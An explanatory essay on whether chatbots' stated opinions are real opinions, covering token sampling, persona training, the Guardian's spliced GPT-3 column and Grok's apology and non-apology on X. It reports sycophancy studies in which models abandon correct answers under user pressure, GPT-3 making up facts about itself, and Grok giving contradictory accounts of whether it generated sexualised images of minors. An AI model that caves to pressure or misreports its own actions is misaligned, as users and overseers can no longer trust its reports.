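# Whether a language model's stated opinions are opinions, and how they can mislead readers

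## How a language model comes to write "I think"

A language model is a program trained on text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on language models, and people ask them for judgements as well as facts, such as whether a joke went too far or a tax is fair. The models often answer in the first person, with phrases like "I think it would be wrong" or "in my view", and readers often take the answers as somebody's considered view. Yet the same model may argue the opposite when someone repeats the question, rewords it or objects to the answer. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have opinions, and part of the disagreement is over what these changes of answer mean. That depends on how the model produces its answers.

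### Choosing the next piece of a word

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, says a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The model takes in the prompt, which is all the text it has to continue, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program running the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The study found that", for instance, a model might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

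The scores come from training. The model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In much of that text, people give their opinions, so a model learns early how such sentences are usually worded.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a program which learned by predicting tokens can do nothing else. This inference treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, and it leaves out later training towards other goals. The mechanism alone therefore does not settle whether a model has opinions, but it does explain why a model can give different answers to the same question.

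The program usually picks the next token by sampling, that is, by a random draw in which likelier tokens come up more often. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the top scores. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(z_i/T) / sum of exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary.

Suppose a user writes, "My brother-in-law has lost his job and hasn't told my sister. Should I tell her? Answer yes or no." This is a forced choice, a question that allows only listed answers. The model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.8, and all other tokens score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is exp(2.0)/(exp(2.0) + exp(1.8)), or about 55%. If a hundred people sent this exact prompt, about 55 would read "yes" and 45 "no".

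The split would be harder to notice if the model weren't told to answer in one word. Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a reply that happens to open with "Yes" will probably go on to give reasons for telling the sister, and one that opens with "No" will probably give reasons for not telling her. Each reader sees a fluent case for one side and no sign of the case for the other. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also sample the tokens in those steps, so two replies to the same question can start to differ at any of them.

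Lowering the temperature makes the answers look more settled:

| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The two scores are the same in every row. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every token keeps a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting programs always pick the top-scoring token instead. All hundred people then read "yes", even though the model scored the two answers almost equally.

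The near-tie still matters at a temperature of zero, because a small change in the scores can reverse the answer. Suppose a slight rewording raises the score of "no" from 1.8 to 2.1. At a temperature of 1, the share of "yes" answers falls from 55% to 47.5%, which hardly anyone would notice. At zero, it falls from 100% to 0%. A model can therefore give the same answer every time to one wording and still be close to giving the other answer.

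Users often cannot choose the temperature. Barolo notes that GPT-5 no longer accepts the setting, and *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 models that reject or ignore it. Each reply from such a model is a single sample drawn at settings the provider chose. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes commercial services whose replies still vary at that setting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes this mainly to servers processing different users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the machine adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. The rounding errors are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is chosen.

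### Where the "I" comes from

After this first stage of training, the model is called a base model, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may well add more questions. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes the early way of getting it to answer. The developer puts a hidden passage before the user's words, introducing a conversation between a human and a clever AI agent and giving a couple of sample exchanges. The user's question comes next, followed by the agent's name with nothing after it. The most likely continuation is then whatever such an agent would say.

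Developers now build that character in by further training. They first train the model on example conversations. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early case, used roughly 13,000 written by people. Human raters then compare alternative replies, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. The result is a persona, which is the character a model is trained or told to present, including its manner and apparent views. According to Barolo, the second step encourages sycophancy, the familiar tendency of a model to side with its user, because it rewards acting like an agreeable assistant.

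In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the model to an author and its persona, "the Assistant", to a character in the author's story. On their account, the first stage of training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and the later stage selects and refines one. This fits some slips well, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked why humans crave sugar and wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as the human writers in its training text would. An "I" or "our" in a reply is therefore weak evidence about what produced it. Marks and colleagues still think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs, much as people talk about those of a character in a novel. They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains.

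The character is also less fixed than a chatbot's steady tone suggests. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three openly available models play up to 275 roles each and recorded the models' internal activity. The activity varied most along a scale with consultants and reviewers, close to the default Assistant, at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. During conversations about coding or practical tasks, it stayed near the Assistant end. It drifted away when users were in emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. Repeatedly asking a chatbot what it "really" thinks is similar to pressing it to reflect in this way, so it may also change the character that replies.

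Text that the user never sees also influences a model's answers. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that comes before the conversation. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) includes a persona description that instructs the model to answer "without giving opinions of your own or taking sides". Someone who talked to that version might conclude that the model had no views, when it had only been instructed not to give them.

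Even the position of an instruction can change a model's answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On a hundred of these conflicts, moving the judging instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of the verdicts. The share ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1. Earlier turns of a conversation can also change the answer, because they are part of the text the model continues. If a user has spent ten minutes complaining about the brother-in-law, the model scores "yes" and "no" based on text that includes those complaints.

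### What would make it an opinion

An opinion here means a fairly stable attitude on a debatable question. Its holder can give reasons for it, and it shows in what the holder says and does. A stated opinion is text with the form of an opinion, whether or not anything holds that opinion.

Suppose a town councillor thinks the high street should be closed to cars. She says so at meetings and to shopkeepers who hate the idea, can explain why, and votes that way. If a traffic survey went badly against her, she might change her mind, and could say what changed it. An actor who plays her on stage speaks the same sentences, perhaps with more conviction, and the next night he may play her opponent. His lines are stated opinions, but they don't show how he would vote.

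To believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not anyone disputes it, so belief is a wider term than opinion. An assertion presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. In Shanahan's example of both, Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he replies, "I think it's Burundi". He means to inform her, and he can look at a map if she doubts him. A chatbot gives Alice the same answer. Shanahan held that a simple question-answering system of that time did not intend to inform her and, properly speaking, did not believe the answer, though he did not rule out belief for every system built on a language model. Philosophers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs or make assertions. One reason for doubt that Millière and Buckner report is that models' outputs are unstable across prompts.

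The comparison with the actor is imperfect because an actor has opinions of his own apart from his role, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable apart from its persona. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests that if a model has a "self" at all, it is the Assistant character.

### Five reasons why an answer changes

The councillor's view would survive being asked about twice. A model's answer may not, and the change can come from five places:

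- Resampling means putting exactly the same prompt to the same model again. The question about the sister brings "yes", and a minute later "no".
- A paraphrase rewords a question and keeps its meaning. "Should I tell her?" brings "yes"; "Ought I to let her know?" brings "no".
- Framing is a change in how a question is presented, such as whose side tells the story. The sibling asks and hears that honesty comes first; the brother-in-law asks and hears that the news is his to break.
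- The user may apply pressure. "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", with no new fact, and the model withdraws its answer.
- The company may change the model or the service behind it. The question that brought "yes" in spring brings "no" in autumn.

Adding these up into one inconsistency score would be a mistake. If resampling alone gives "yes" 55 times in a hundred, neither answer represents the model better than the other, though the split may fairly reflect a close question. A reader who sees only one answer can be misled by taking it for the model's settled view. Repeating the prompt reveals the split, and researchers can summarise the spread of answers in a single number, the entropy.

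To test whether wording affects a model's verdicts, researchers have to change the prompt, not just repeat it. They compute a flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the prompt does, and compare it with how much the verdicts vary anyway. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with 2,939 conflicts. Three runs of an unchanged prompt failed to agree in about 8% of cases. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which they treat as within the noise. The edits may have had a small effect, though, since for GPT-4.1, the steadiest of the four models, they flipped 7.3% of verdicts, compared with 3.9% for repetition. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, far more than random variation can explain. A model may therefore give consistent verdicts on each version of a story and still have no stable view of the conflict.

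Deference to the user is a separate fault, and training that makes a model's verdicts more consistent can leave it unchanged. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained to argue about moral questions, with rewards based on its own scoring. When the experimenters reversed the order of the options, the original model changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs and the trained model in only 6.6%. But when the trained model heard the same conflict from each side, it sided with both narrators about as often as the original had (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often.

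A model can also change its answer for a good reason. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between changing an answer because the user pushes back and changing it because of evidence. In one of their examples, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then says he is a poet when the user asks whether it is sure. In another, a model wrongly attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then reads a reference note and corrects its answer to Max Bruch. Averaged across four sets of questions, each of four small models abandoned between 17% and 74% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected between 54% and 64% of its wrong ones when shown evidence. The program always chose the top-scoring token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Training models to resist pressure often made them worse at correcting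 errors when shown evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, one model gave way to pressure less often after training, by 33 percentage points, but its rate of learning from evidence also fell by about 50 points.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in newer systems. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. The suggestion was correct in half of the questions. Some of Opus's apparent independence is therefore reluctance to change its answer at all.

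These experiments used questions with right answers, which a question about a sister's marriage doesn't have. One of Shapira and colleagues' principles still applies, which is that a revision should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. If the user adds that the sister is about to sign a mortgage and the model changes its answer from "no" to "yes", it has responded to a reason, as the councillor would if she changed her mind because of her traffic survey.

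A difference between two answers is the weakest evidence about a model's views when the model or the service has changed in between, because the answers may come from effectively different systems. Users may have no way of knowing about the change. According to *An Introduction to Character Training*, a 2026 lecture from RLHF Book, companies make small changes to a model's personality over time, and public test results often do not show them.

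When a model writes "I think", the text may or may not reflect a view that persists across conversations and responds more to reasons than to phrasing or insistence. If it doesn't, readers aren't necessarily misled. A theatre audience isn't misled by the opinions actors state, because it knows they are acting. But people who ask a chatbot for advice may not understand that it can write "I think" without holding a view, and they may act on what they read.

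## The Guardian's column by GPT-3, assembled from eight drafts

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion column headed "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The text came mostly from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had opened to a limited group of users. Its robot narrator assures readers that it means them no harm. Laura Smith, a writer, quotes the line "My brain is boiling with ideas!" in *California Magazine*. She remembered wondering how long she had before she became obsolete. Readers shared the column more than 46,000 times within three days, according to *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020).

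The editors' note at the end gives reasons to doubt that a machine wrote the whole column, or that the machine had a view about AI and wanted to share it. Someone who saw only the headline would have concluded the first and might also have thought the second.

### From the prompt to the page

People chose the column's thesis before GPT-3 wrote anything. Guardian staff and Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, wrote a prompt asking for an op-ed of about 500 words on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". They also supplied a first-person opening that began "I am not a human. I am Artificial Intelligence", mentioned Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, and promised to convince readers not to worry. The prompt included an argument for the model to use, that self-driving cars would make roads safer because computers make fewer errors than people. *How persuasive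 is AI-generated argumentation?*, Hinton and Wagemans's analysis of the column in the journal *Argument and Computation*, reprints the whole prompt.

GPT-3 was a base model, so it treated all this as text to continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports that when GPT-3 was given the first sentence of a news story, it often wrote replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. The researchers got news stories only after putting three complete ones in the prompt. The Guardian's opening likewise led GPT-3 to write a reassuring robot's speech.

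Porr generated eight outputs from the prompt. In a note quoted in Mind Matters' *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?*, the editors called each one "unique, interesting" and said each "advanced a different argument". They wrote that they could have run a single essay but picked the best parts of each to show the model's range of styles. They cut some lines and paragraphs and moved others. They said this took less time than editing many human op-eds.

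Nobody outside the newspaper knew how much the editors had cut. TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here's why* (2020) compares the published column, at a little over 1,100 words, with 4,000 words of drafts, or eight drafts at the requested 500 words each. By that count, the editors cut nearly three-quarters of the material. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a privacy group in New York, estimated that they cut nearly 90% in *A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3*, a reply that the Guardian ran the same week. His estimate would mean drafts of about 1,400 words each, which is possible because the editors later reported that GPT-3 had ignored the word limit.

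People wrote some of the column's wording, including its most direct appeal for trust. Four consecutive sentences that Smith quotes from the column match the prompt almost exactly, from the Hawking warning to "Artificial intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." Porr told Smith that all the content came from the model's output, though not verbatim. The model may have repeated these sentences from the prompt, or the editors may have pasted them in.

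### Eight arguments for one conclusion

The note's remark about different arguments is its most useful part for judging whether GPT-3 had an opinion. The eight outputs are a small case of resampling, and the reasons changed from one to the next. This is weaker evidence against an opinion than it may seem, because different reasons for a conclusion need not conflict. A councillor who wants the high street closed to cars could sincerely write eight speeches for it, one about asthma and another about shop rents.

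The larger problem is that the prompt told GPT-3 what to conclude. To find out whether it leaned either way, the editors would have had to leave the question open, or also ask for a column on why people should fear AI and compare the results. If a model argues whichever side it is asked to, that shows it can write arguments, but not that it holds either view. Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, later got both an apology and a refusal to apologise by asking for each.

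GPT-3 did not keep to the conclusion it was given. It wrote that "Eradicating humanity seems like a rather useless endeavor to me", but also "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind", because people will program it to pursue misguided goals. Diggit Magazine's *How an 'essay writing robot' is echoing the voice of its creators* treats these lines as a contradiction and traces it to conflicting views in the training text. The two lines are compatible, since a robot could destroy humankind without wanting to, but a writer who believed that humans had nothing to fear would be unlikely to have included the second.

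The published text does not show how both lines got in, and only the drafts could settle it. The lines may come from different drafts, in which case the editors gave a single narrator two positions that GPT-3 had produced separately. One draft may instead have contained both, which is also plausible because OpenAI's paper lists self-contradiction among GPT-3's known faults.

### The missing drafts

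Critics asked for those drafts on the day the column appeared. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) criticized the newspaper for publishing neither the original outputs nor its edits, which left readers unable to judge whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved most of the credit. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, said the eight essays would have been interesting to see and that splicing them misinformed anyone who skipped the fine print. Science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam e-mails and crediting the spammers with *Hamlet*.

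Amana Fontanella-Khan, the Guardian US opinion editor who commissioned the piece, replied to such criticism in her interview with Tobitt. She said the drafts varied so much in style and argument that she wanted to include as much of that range as possible. Running only one would have left out the others, and running all eight "would have seemed like just too much". Her team also pulled out the best and most interesting arguments, as it does with human writers' submissions. She thought the result was representative of GPT-3's best outputs.

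That may be a fair description of the column, but a model's best passages are poor evidence of what it usually writes. The comparison with human writers is also weaker than she suggests. The TechTalks critic had worked with many publications, and none had ever asked him for eight versions of an article so it could choose the best parts. Columnists normally decide what to argue before they submit a piece, and they can object if an edit changes their meaning. GPT-3 had no chance to approve the final text, and its approval probably wouldn't have meant anything.

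The newspaper released more on 11 September, in a guide to how it had edited the column. According to Hinton and Wagemans, the guide reproduced one output in full and acknowledged problems such as random lists taken from the internet. They concluded that this output could not have passed as a normal opinion piece, and that the note's claims about how little editing was needed were "somewhat exaggerated". Readers can still learn little from one draft about how much the eight differed. Eric Holloway, writing in Mind Matters, tried to find where drafts had been joined by comparing letter frequencies in successive stretches of the column, and he reported two breaks. But letter frequencies can also shift when the subject changes, so his method cannot distinguish such a change from a join.

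### How selection makes an author

An experiment published a few months earlier had measured how much difference selection makes. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, the first two lines of poems by professional poets and had it write several continuations of each. The researchers picked the best continuation for one group of readers and drew one at random from the same outputs for another. Each reader saw ten pairs of poems, with one human and one machine-made poem in each pair, and could earn money for telling them apart.

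Readers who saw the randomly drawn poems identified the right one in 6.55 pairs out of ten on average. Those who saw the hand-picked poems averaged 5.37, which was not reliably better than guessing. Both groups saw poems from the same model, so it seemed more capable to the second group because people had selected its poems.

The experiment tested whether poems could pass as human, not whether readers credit a text with a point of view. GPT-3 also needed less help with fluency than GPT-2 did. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that readers told short GPT-3 news stories from real ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's researchers had a program pick the outputs to rule out cherry-picking. The Guardian's editors therefore probably didn't need eight drafts to get grammatical, human-sounding sentences. Choosing from the drafts gave them a narrator that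 may have been livelier and more purposeful than the one in any single draft.

Porr had already done something similar on his own. According to MultiLingual's *The GPT-3 AI Language Model Might Be on Your Newsfeed*, he started a blog called Adolos and wrote a title and introduction for each post. GPT-3 generated several versions of the post from these, and he pasted in one of them with little or no editing. The blog drew more than 26,000 visitors in two weeks. They saw only the version he chose and had no way of knowing there were others.

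### Testing the arguments

Hinton and Wagemans evaluated the column's arguments as they would those in a human text. They found arguments in nine of its seventeen paragraphs. The others contained unsupported assertions, questions or text from the people who set the task. Of the nine, they left out two that repeated earlier points and two that argued against the assigned thesis. They checked whether the remaining five were relevant, gave reasons that supported the conclusion, and used clear language.

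Only one of the column's arguments passed Hinton and Wagemans's assessment. In it, the robot argues that it is a servant of humans because it does only what they program it to do. Hinton and Wagemans accepted the inference but doubted that it would reassure anybody, since humans can program machines to harm other humans. Another argument was circular: people need not worry about the robot because they have nothing to fear. In a third, the robot cites an unnamed American reader's praise as evidence that its writing contributes to the debate about AI.

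People hold plenty of opinions for bad reasons, so the column's bad arguments do not show that GPT-3 lacked an opinion. Its confusion about who is speaking is better evidence. The narrator introduces itself as a machine, but in a passage on robot rights it writes that "Robots are just like us", as though it were human. Hinton and Wagemans thought this mistake, more than any other, marked the author as non-human, since people usually know who they are when they argue. The narrator also recalls that editors killed its earlier op-eds, although nothing in the prompt mentions earlier op-eds or American readers. These lines would make sense coming from a human columnist, but as statements by GPT-3 about itself they are made up.

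Faults like these are weak evidence about present models. By early 2022 OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further to make InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that raters preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably. A current chatbot, trained to present a steady persona, would probably keep to the word limit and stay in its role as a robot. Eight drafts from it might vary less, or vary in ways that are harder to spot. The Guardian's experiment cannot show which, but publishing a single draft would hide the variation in either case.

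### Whose view was it?

Cahn argued that the column was entirely human work because people chose its argument, perspective, goal and format, and in his view those choices constitute authorship. This is persuasive about authorship, but it doesn't show that the column expressed those people's opinion, since an editor can commission a case she doesn't believe. The Guardian asked GPT-3 to calm readers' fears but put "Are you scared yet, human?" at the top, which Diggit Magazine interprets as a sign of what the editors expected to attract clicks. Fontanella-Khan looked for the most thought-provoking passages, not ones the editors agreed with.

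The column's opinions might instead belong to the people who wrote the training text. Porr told Tobitt that, "rather than having its own opinion", GPT-3 finds the strings of words that most often go with a prompt on the internet. An essay in Diggit Magazine goes further and reads the column as a catalogue of the beliefs of people with influence online. It cites the column's unflattering picture of the Luddites, the nineteenth-century workers who smashed textile machines. That picture resembles Silicon Valley's use of the word, which suggests a connection, but the essay does not trace any line to a source. Even if it had, that would not show that the column gives those writers' opinions, because the prompt asked for only one side of the argument and none of them agreed to the result.

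Fontanella-Khan thought GPT-3 had "an interesting perspective on things", although she also attributed its range of opinions to the many ways people write online. If its perspective changed with each draft, it was not stable enough to count as an opinion. Quite possibly, nobody involved held the view in the column. A press officer can also state a view she doesn't share, which philosophers call proxy assertion, but she speaks for an employer who has a position and can be held to it, whereas the Guardian never presented the robot's promises as its own.

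Opinion pages now face the reverse, in which a person signs text that a model wrote. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* that the financier Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged in 2026 using AI for an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal. Readers can ask him to defend the op-ed because he signed it, however it was written. The Journal lets its opinion writers use AI without telling readers, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*. When the journalism site Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers, none of the editors who replied would accept an op-ed written by AI.

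Newspapers may already be publishing opinion pieces that contain AI-written text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a software check of 45,000 opinion pieces from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post. The pieces were 6.4 times more likely than the same papers' news articles to contain text that the software attributed to AI. The researchers also examined 200 flagged newspaper articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the writers had not disclosed using AI.

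## Grok's apology and its refusal to apologise

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on Elon Musk's social network X, where users tag it in a post and it replies in public. In late December 2025 Grok gained a button for editing pictures, as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported for the German broadcaster DW. Users began asking for sexualised pictures of real people, and some of the images that Grok produced were of minors.

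Over the following days, the account posted both an apology and a refusal to apologise in response to users' requests. xAI did not issue either statement in its own name, but several news outlets reported the apology as Grok's or the company's position.

### One request for remorse, one for defiance

The apology concerned an image from 28 December. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* quotes both the apology and the prompt, in which a user asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok's reply appeared on 31 December. It opened with "Dear Community", expressed deep regret, and included the line "It was a failure in safeguards, and I'm sorry for any harm caused." It ended with an assurance that xAI was reviewing the matter.

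The other request was for "a defiant non-apology". Grok kept the salutation from the apology but changed almost everything else, writing, "Some folks got upset over an AI image I generated—big deal." It suggested that people who couldn't handle innovation log off, and signed the reply "Unapologetically, Grok". Other users asked for the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*, which explains the headline of The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026).

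In each case the user chose the attitude Grok expressed, much as the Guardian chose the thesis of its column. The facts in the apology may also have come from the conversation. The London Economic reports that a user asked Grok to estimate the ages of two children in a picture and then asked about the legal consequences. The apology contains an age estimate and a remark about US law. If Grok wrote the apology in the same thread, it was probably restating its earlier answers as an apology.

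Grok also replied to people who had not asked for an apology or a defiant note. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* reports that on Thursday 1 January a user asked Grok whether it had generated such images. It answered that it had "reviewed recent interactions" and that there were isolated cases. On Friday it told one user that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", and another that it did not generate such images of children at all. The contradiction between Thursday's admission and Friday's denial is worse than the one between the two notes, because someone who asks whether a thing happened is trying to find out, while someone who requests a defiant note already knows roughly what it will say.

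### Who had spoken?

An early Reuters report, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026), quoted the admission and the promise of urgent fixes as statements by Grok. The reporters also e-mailed xAI for comment and received the message "Legacy Media Lies". The Daily Beast received the same message and described it as an automatic response. When the Canadian broadcaster CTV News asked xAI whether a spokesperson had written the statement on Grok's account or the AI had generated it, xAI sent the same reply.

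Other outlets named different speakers. Newsweek's headline attributed an apology to Grok, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age that collected several such headlines. The Daily Beast's attributed an admission to X. DW wrote that Grok was "searching for solutions". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism After Grok Chatbox is Used to Create Sexualised* wrongly credited an apology to "the people behind the chatbox". The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentioned that a user had asked for the apology, but only below the headline.

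The Present Age essay argues that such coverage let xAI's executives avoid responsibility. Readers would think that someone at the company had found the problem and was fixing it, but the company had only insulted the reporters who asked. The argument is good, and it doesn't depend on the claim in the essay's title. Even if Grok were sentient, it could not commit xAI to anything by writing a note at a stranger's request on X.

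The mistake is also easy to make. The same essay complains that xAI blames "unauthorized modifications" or "lapses in safeguards" after every scandal, but the second phrase came from the chatbot's reply on Friday.

### The apology that xAI does seem to have written

Reporters had some reason to think xAI might speak through Grok's account, because it apparently had done so six months earlier. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler, and on 8 July xAI stopped the account from replying. On 12 July the account posted an update that said, "First off, we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced."

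Gold's CNN report, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, attributed the apology to the company, while Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) attributed it to the team behind the chatbot. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* opened with the chatbot apologising, but ended with a postscript saying that the posts "appear to be an official statement from xAI".

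The postscript is probably right. The July text refers to @grok in the third person and is not a reply to a user's request. It dates a faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, says the update was live for 16 hours, and quotes the instructions that caused the trouble. A chatbot could have invented all of these details, but it is much less likely to have published the new system prompt or switched its own account back on. xAI did both at about the time of the statement. The statement is unsigned, though, so "appears" is still the right word.

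Once the account was running again, the chatbot gave its own version of events. It told one user that "we fixed a bug" which had turned "me into an unwitting echo for extremist posts". Earlier that week, it had explained its use of the name MechaHitler as "pure satire", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company's explanation and the chatbot's appeared under the same account name, and both used "we".

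The surrounding thread gives a better clue, since a post that answers a user's prompt is probably the chatbot's. News stories usually quote posts without the thread, which makes January's "we've identified lapses in safeguards" look more like July's company statement than a chatbot's reply. Landymore, in *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children*, credits Ars Technica with spotting that reply and calls its pronoun a royal "we".

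Reporters had also had a warning that Grok's explanations of events could be unreliable. After X briefly suspended the Grok account in August 2025, the chatbot offered several explanations, including technical bugs, the platform's rules on hateful conduct and its own statements about Gaza. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) quotes Musk's response that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that Grok 4 had been found searching Musk's posts before it answered contentious questions. However, Grok could share some of his views without knowing what his company was doing.

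xAI's own rules now disown such text in general terms. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from April, warn that Grok may produce output that "does not represent xAI's views". The company has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October, keep the warning under the new name. Both versions came after the January episode, and both exclude Grok on X, which falls under X's terms instead.

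### What an apology requires

Whether Grok could have apologised on its own behalf is a separate question. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that chatbots produce only the outward form of an apology. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130, without saying what the answer was. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right.

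The philosopher Nick Smith calls the weightiest kind of apology "categorical" and describes twelve typical features. These include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, and having the standing to apologise because the wrong was one's own. The apology must reach the victim and commit the speaker to reform and redress. The speaker must also mean it, instead of saying what someone else has told them to say. A bank's recorded apology to customers waiting on hold is at the other end of the scale.

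Judged by its wording, Grok's note fits Smith's list better than the recording does. It describes the wrong, refers to the ethical and legal standards involved, and says that somebody is working on prevention. But it addresses a "Community" rather than the children or their families, and Grok was told to write it. These shortcomings don't settle whether the note is an apology, because Smith treats his list as an ideal that real apologies can miss. Magnus and colleagues accept this and look for firmer grounds for deciding.

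One reason to doubt that Grok can apologise is that apologising is an act, like an umpire's call, and needs more than the ability to state facts. The speaker also needs first-person attitudes, such as the understanding that "I did this". Magnus and colleagues think that a chatbot writes "I" only because its training text is full of the word. A person who hears somebody say "I am angry" doesn't conclude that she is angry herself, and Magnus and colleagues see no reason to think that a chatbot gets first-person beliefs by echoing such sentences.

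The other is moral. Accepting an apology means treating the apologiser as accountable and able to commit to behaving differently. Many chatbots keep no record from one conversation to the next, and they tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. Magnus and colleagues argue that even if a chatbot did better after apologising, the improvement wouldn't show a change of heart.

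Magnus and colleagues also consider a defence of chatbot apologies as useful make-believe. People can use talk of Orion's belt to find a patch of sky without believing there is a hunter in it. Similarly, someone can treat a chatbot's factual statements as if a speaker had made them, and learn something if the statements are reliable. But pretending that a chatbot is sorry usually leads only to further pretence about the chatbot. Magnus and colleagues allow that this could change if chatbots apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused when they had done nothing wrong, since an apology would then carry information. Grok's notes don't meet this condition, because it produced both an apology for the image and a dismissal of it, according to what the user ordered.

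### If Grok did have beliefs

Part of this argument assumes that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which other philosophers dispute. So suppose Grok did believe that it had generated the image and that doing so was wrong.

If language models can have beliefs, Magnus and colleagues can't conclude that they are unable to apologise simply because they have none. They expect this objection and argue instead from first-person attitudes, but their point that a model only echoes other people's use of "I" seems weaker than they suggest. Children also learn the word from other people, and how a speaker learned a word doesn't show what the speaker can now do with it. A model that reliably distinguished its own past output from another system's would have at least part of what they ask for. Grok did badly by that standard, admitting to the images on Thursday and denying them on Friday.

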